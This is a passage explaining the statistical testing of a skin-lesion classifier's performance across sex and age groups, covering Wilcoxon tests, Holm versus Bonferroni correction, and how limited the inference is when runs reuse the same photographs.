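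An additional Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.0625. With five pairs, that is the lowest value the test can produce. Even if the model had done 50 points worse for men in every run, this test would not have been significant at 0.05.

In the comparison of three age groups, the four measures had p-values of 0.0067, 0.0150, 0.0224 and 0.0408. All four were significant after Holm's correction, but only the first would have been after Bonferroni's. The test still didn't show which age group the model performed worst on. People under 40 had the highest accuracy but the lowest macro-F1, and their 209 images included only two melanomas.

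These p-values describe variation between training runs, not between patients, because every run used the same photographs. If ten runs had shown the same average difference between women and men with the same spread, the unadjusted p-value would have fallen to about 0.0003 with no new patients. More runs also would not fix the shortage of cases. Macro-F1 gives each diagnosis equal weight, and for men three of the four diagnoses together had only 70 photographs.
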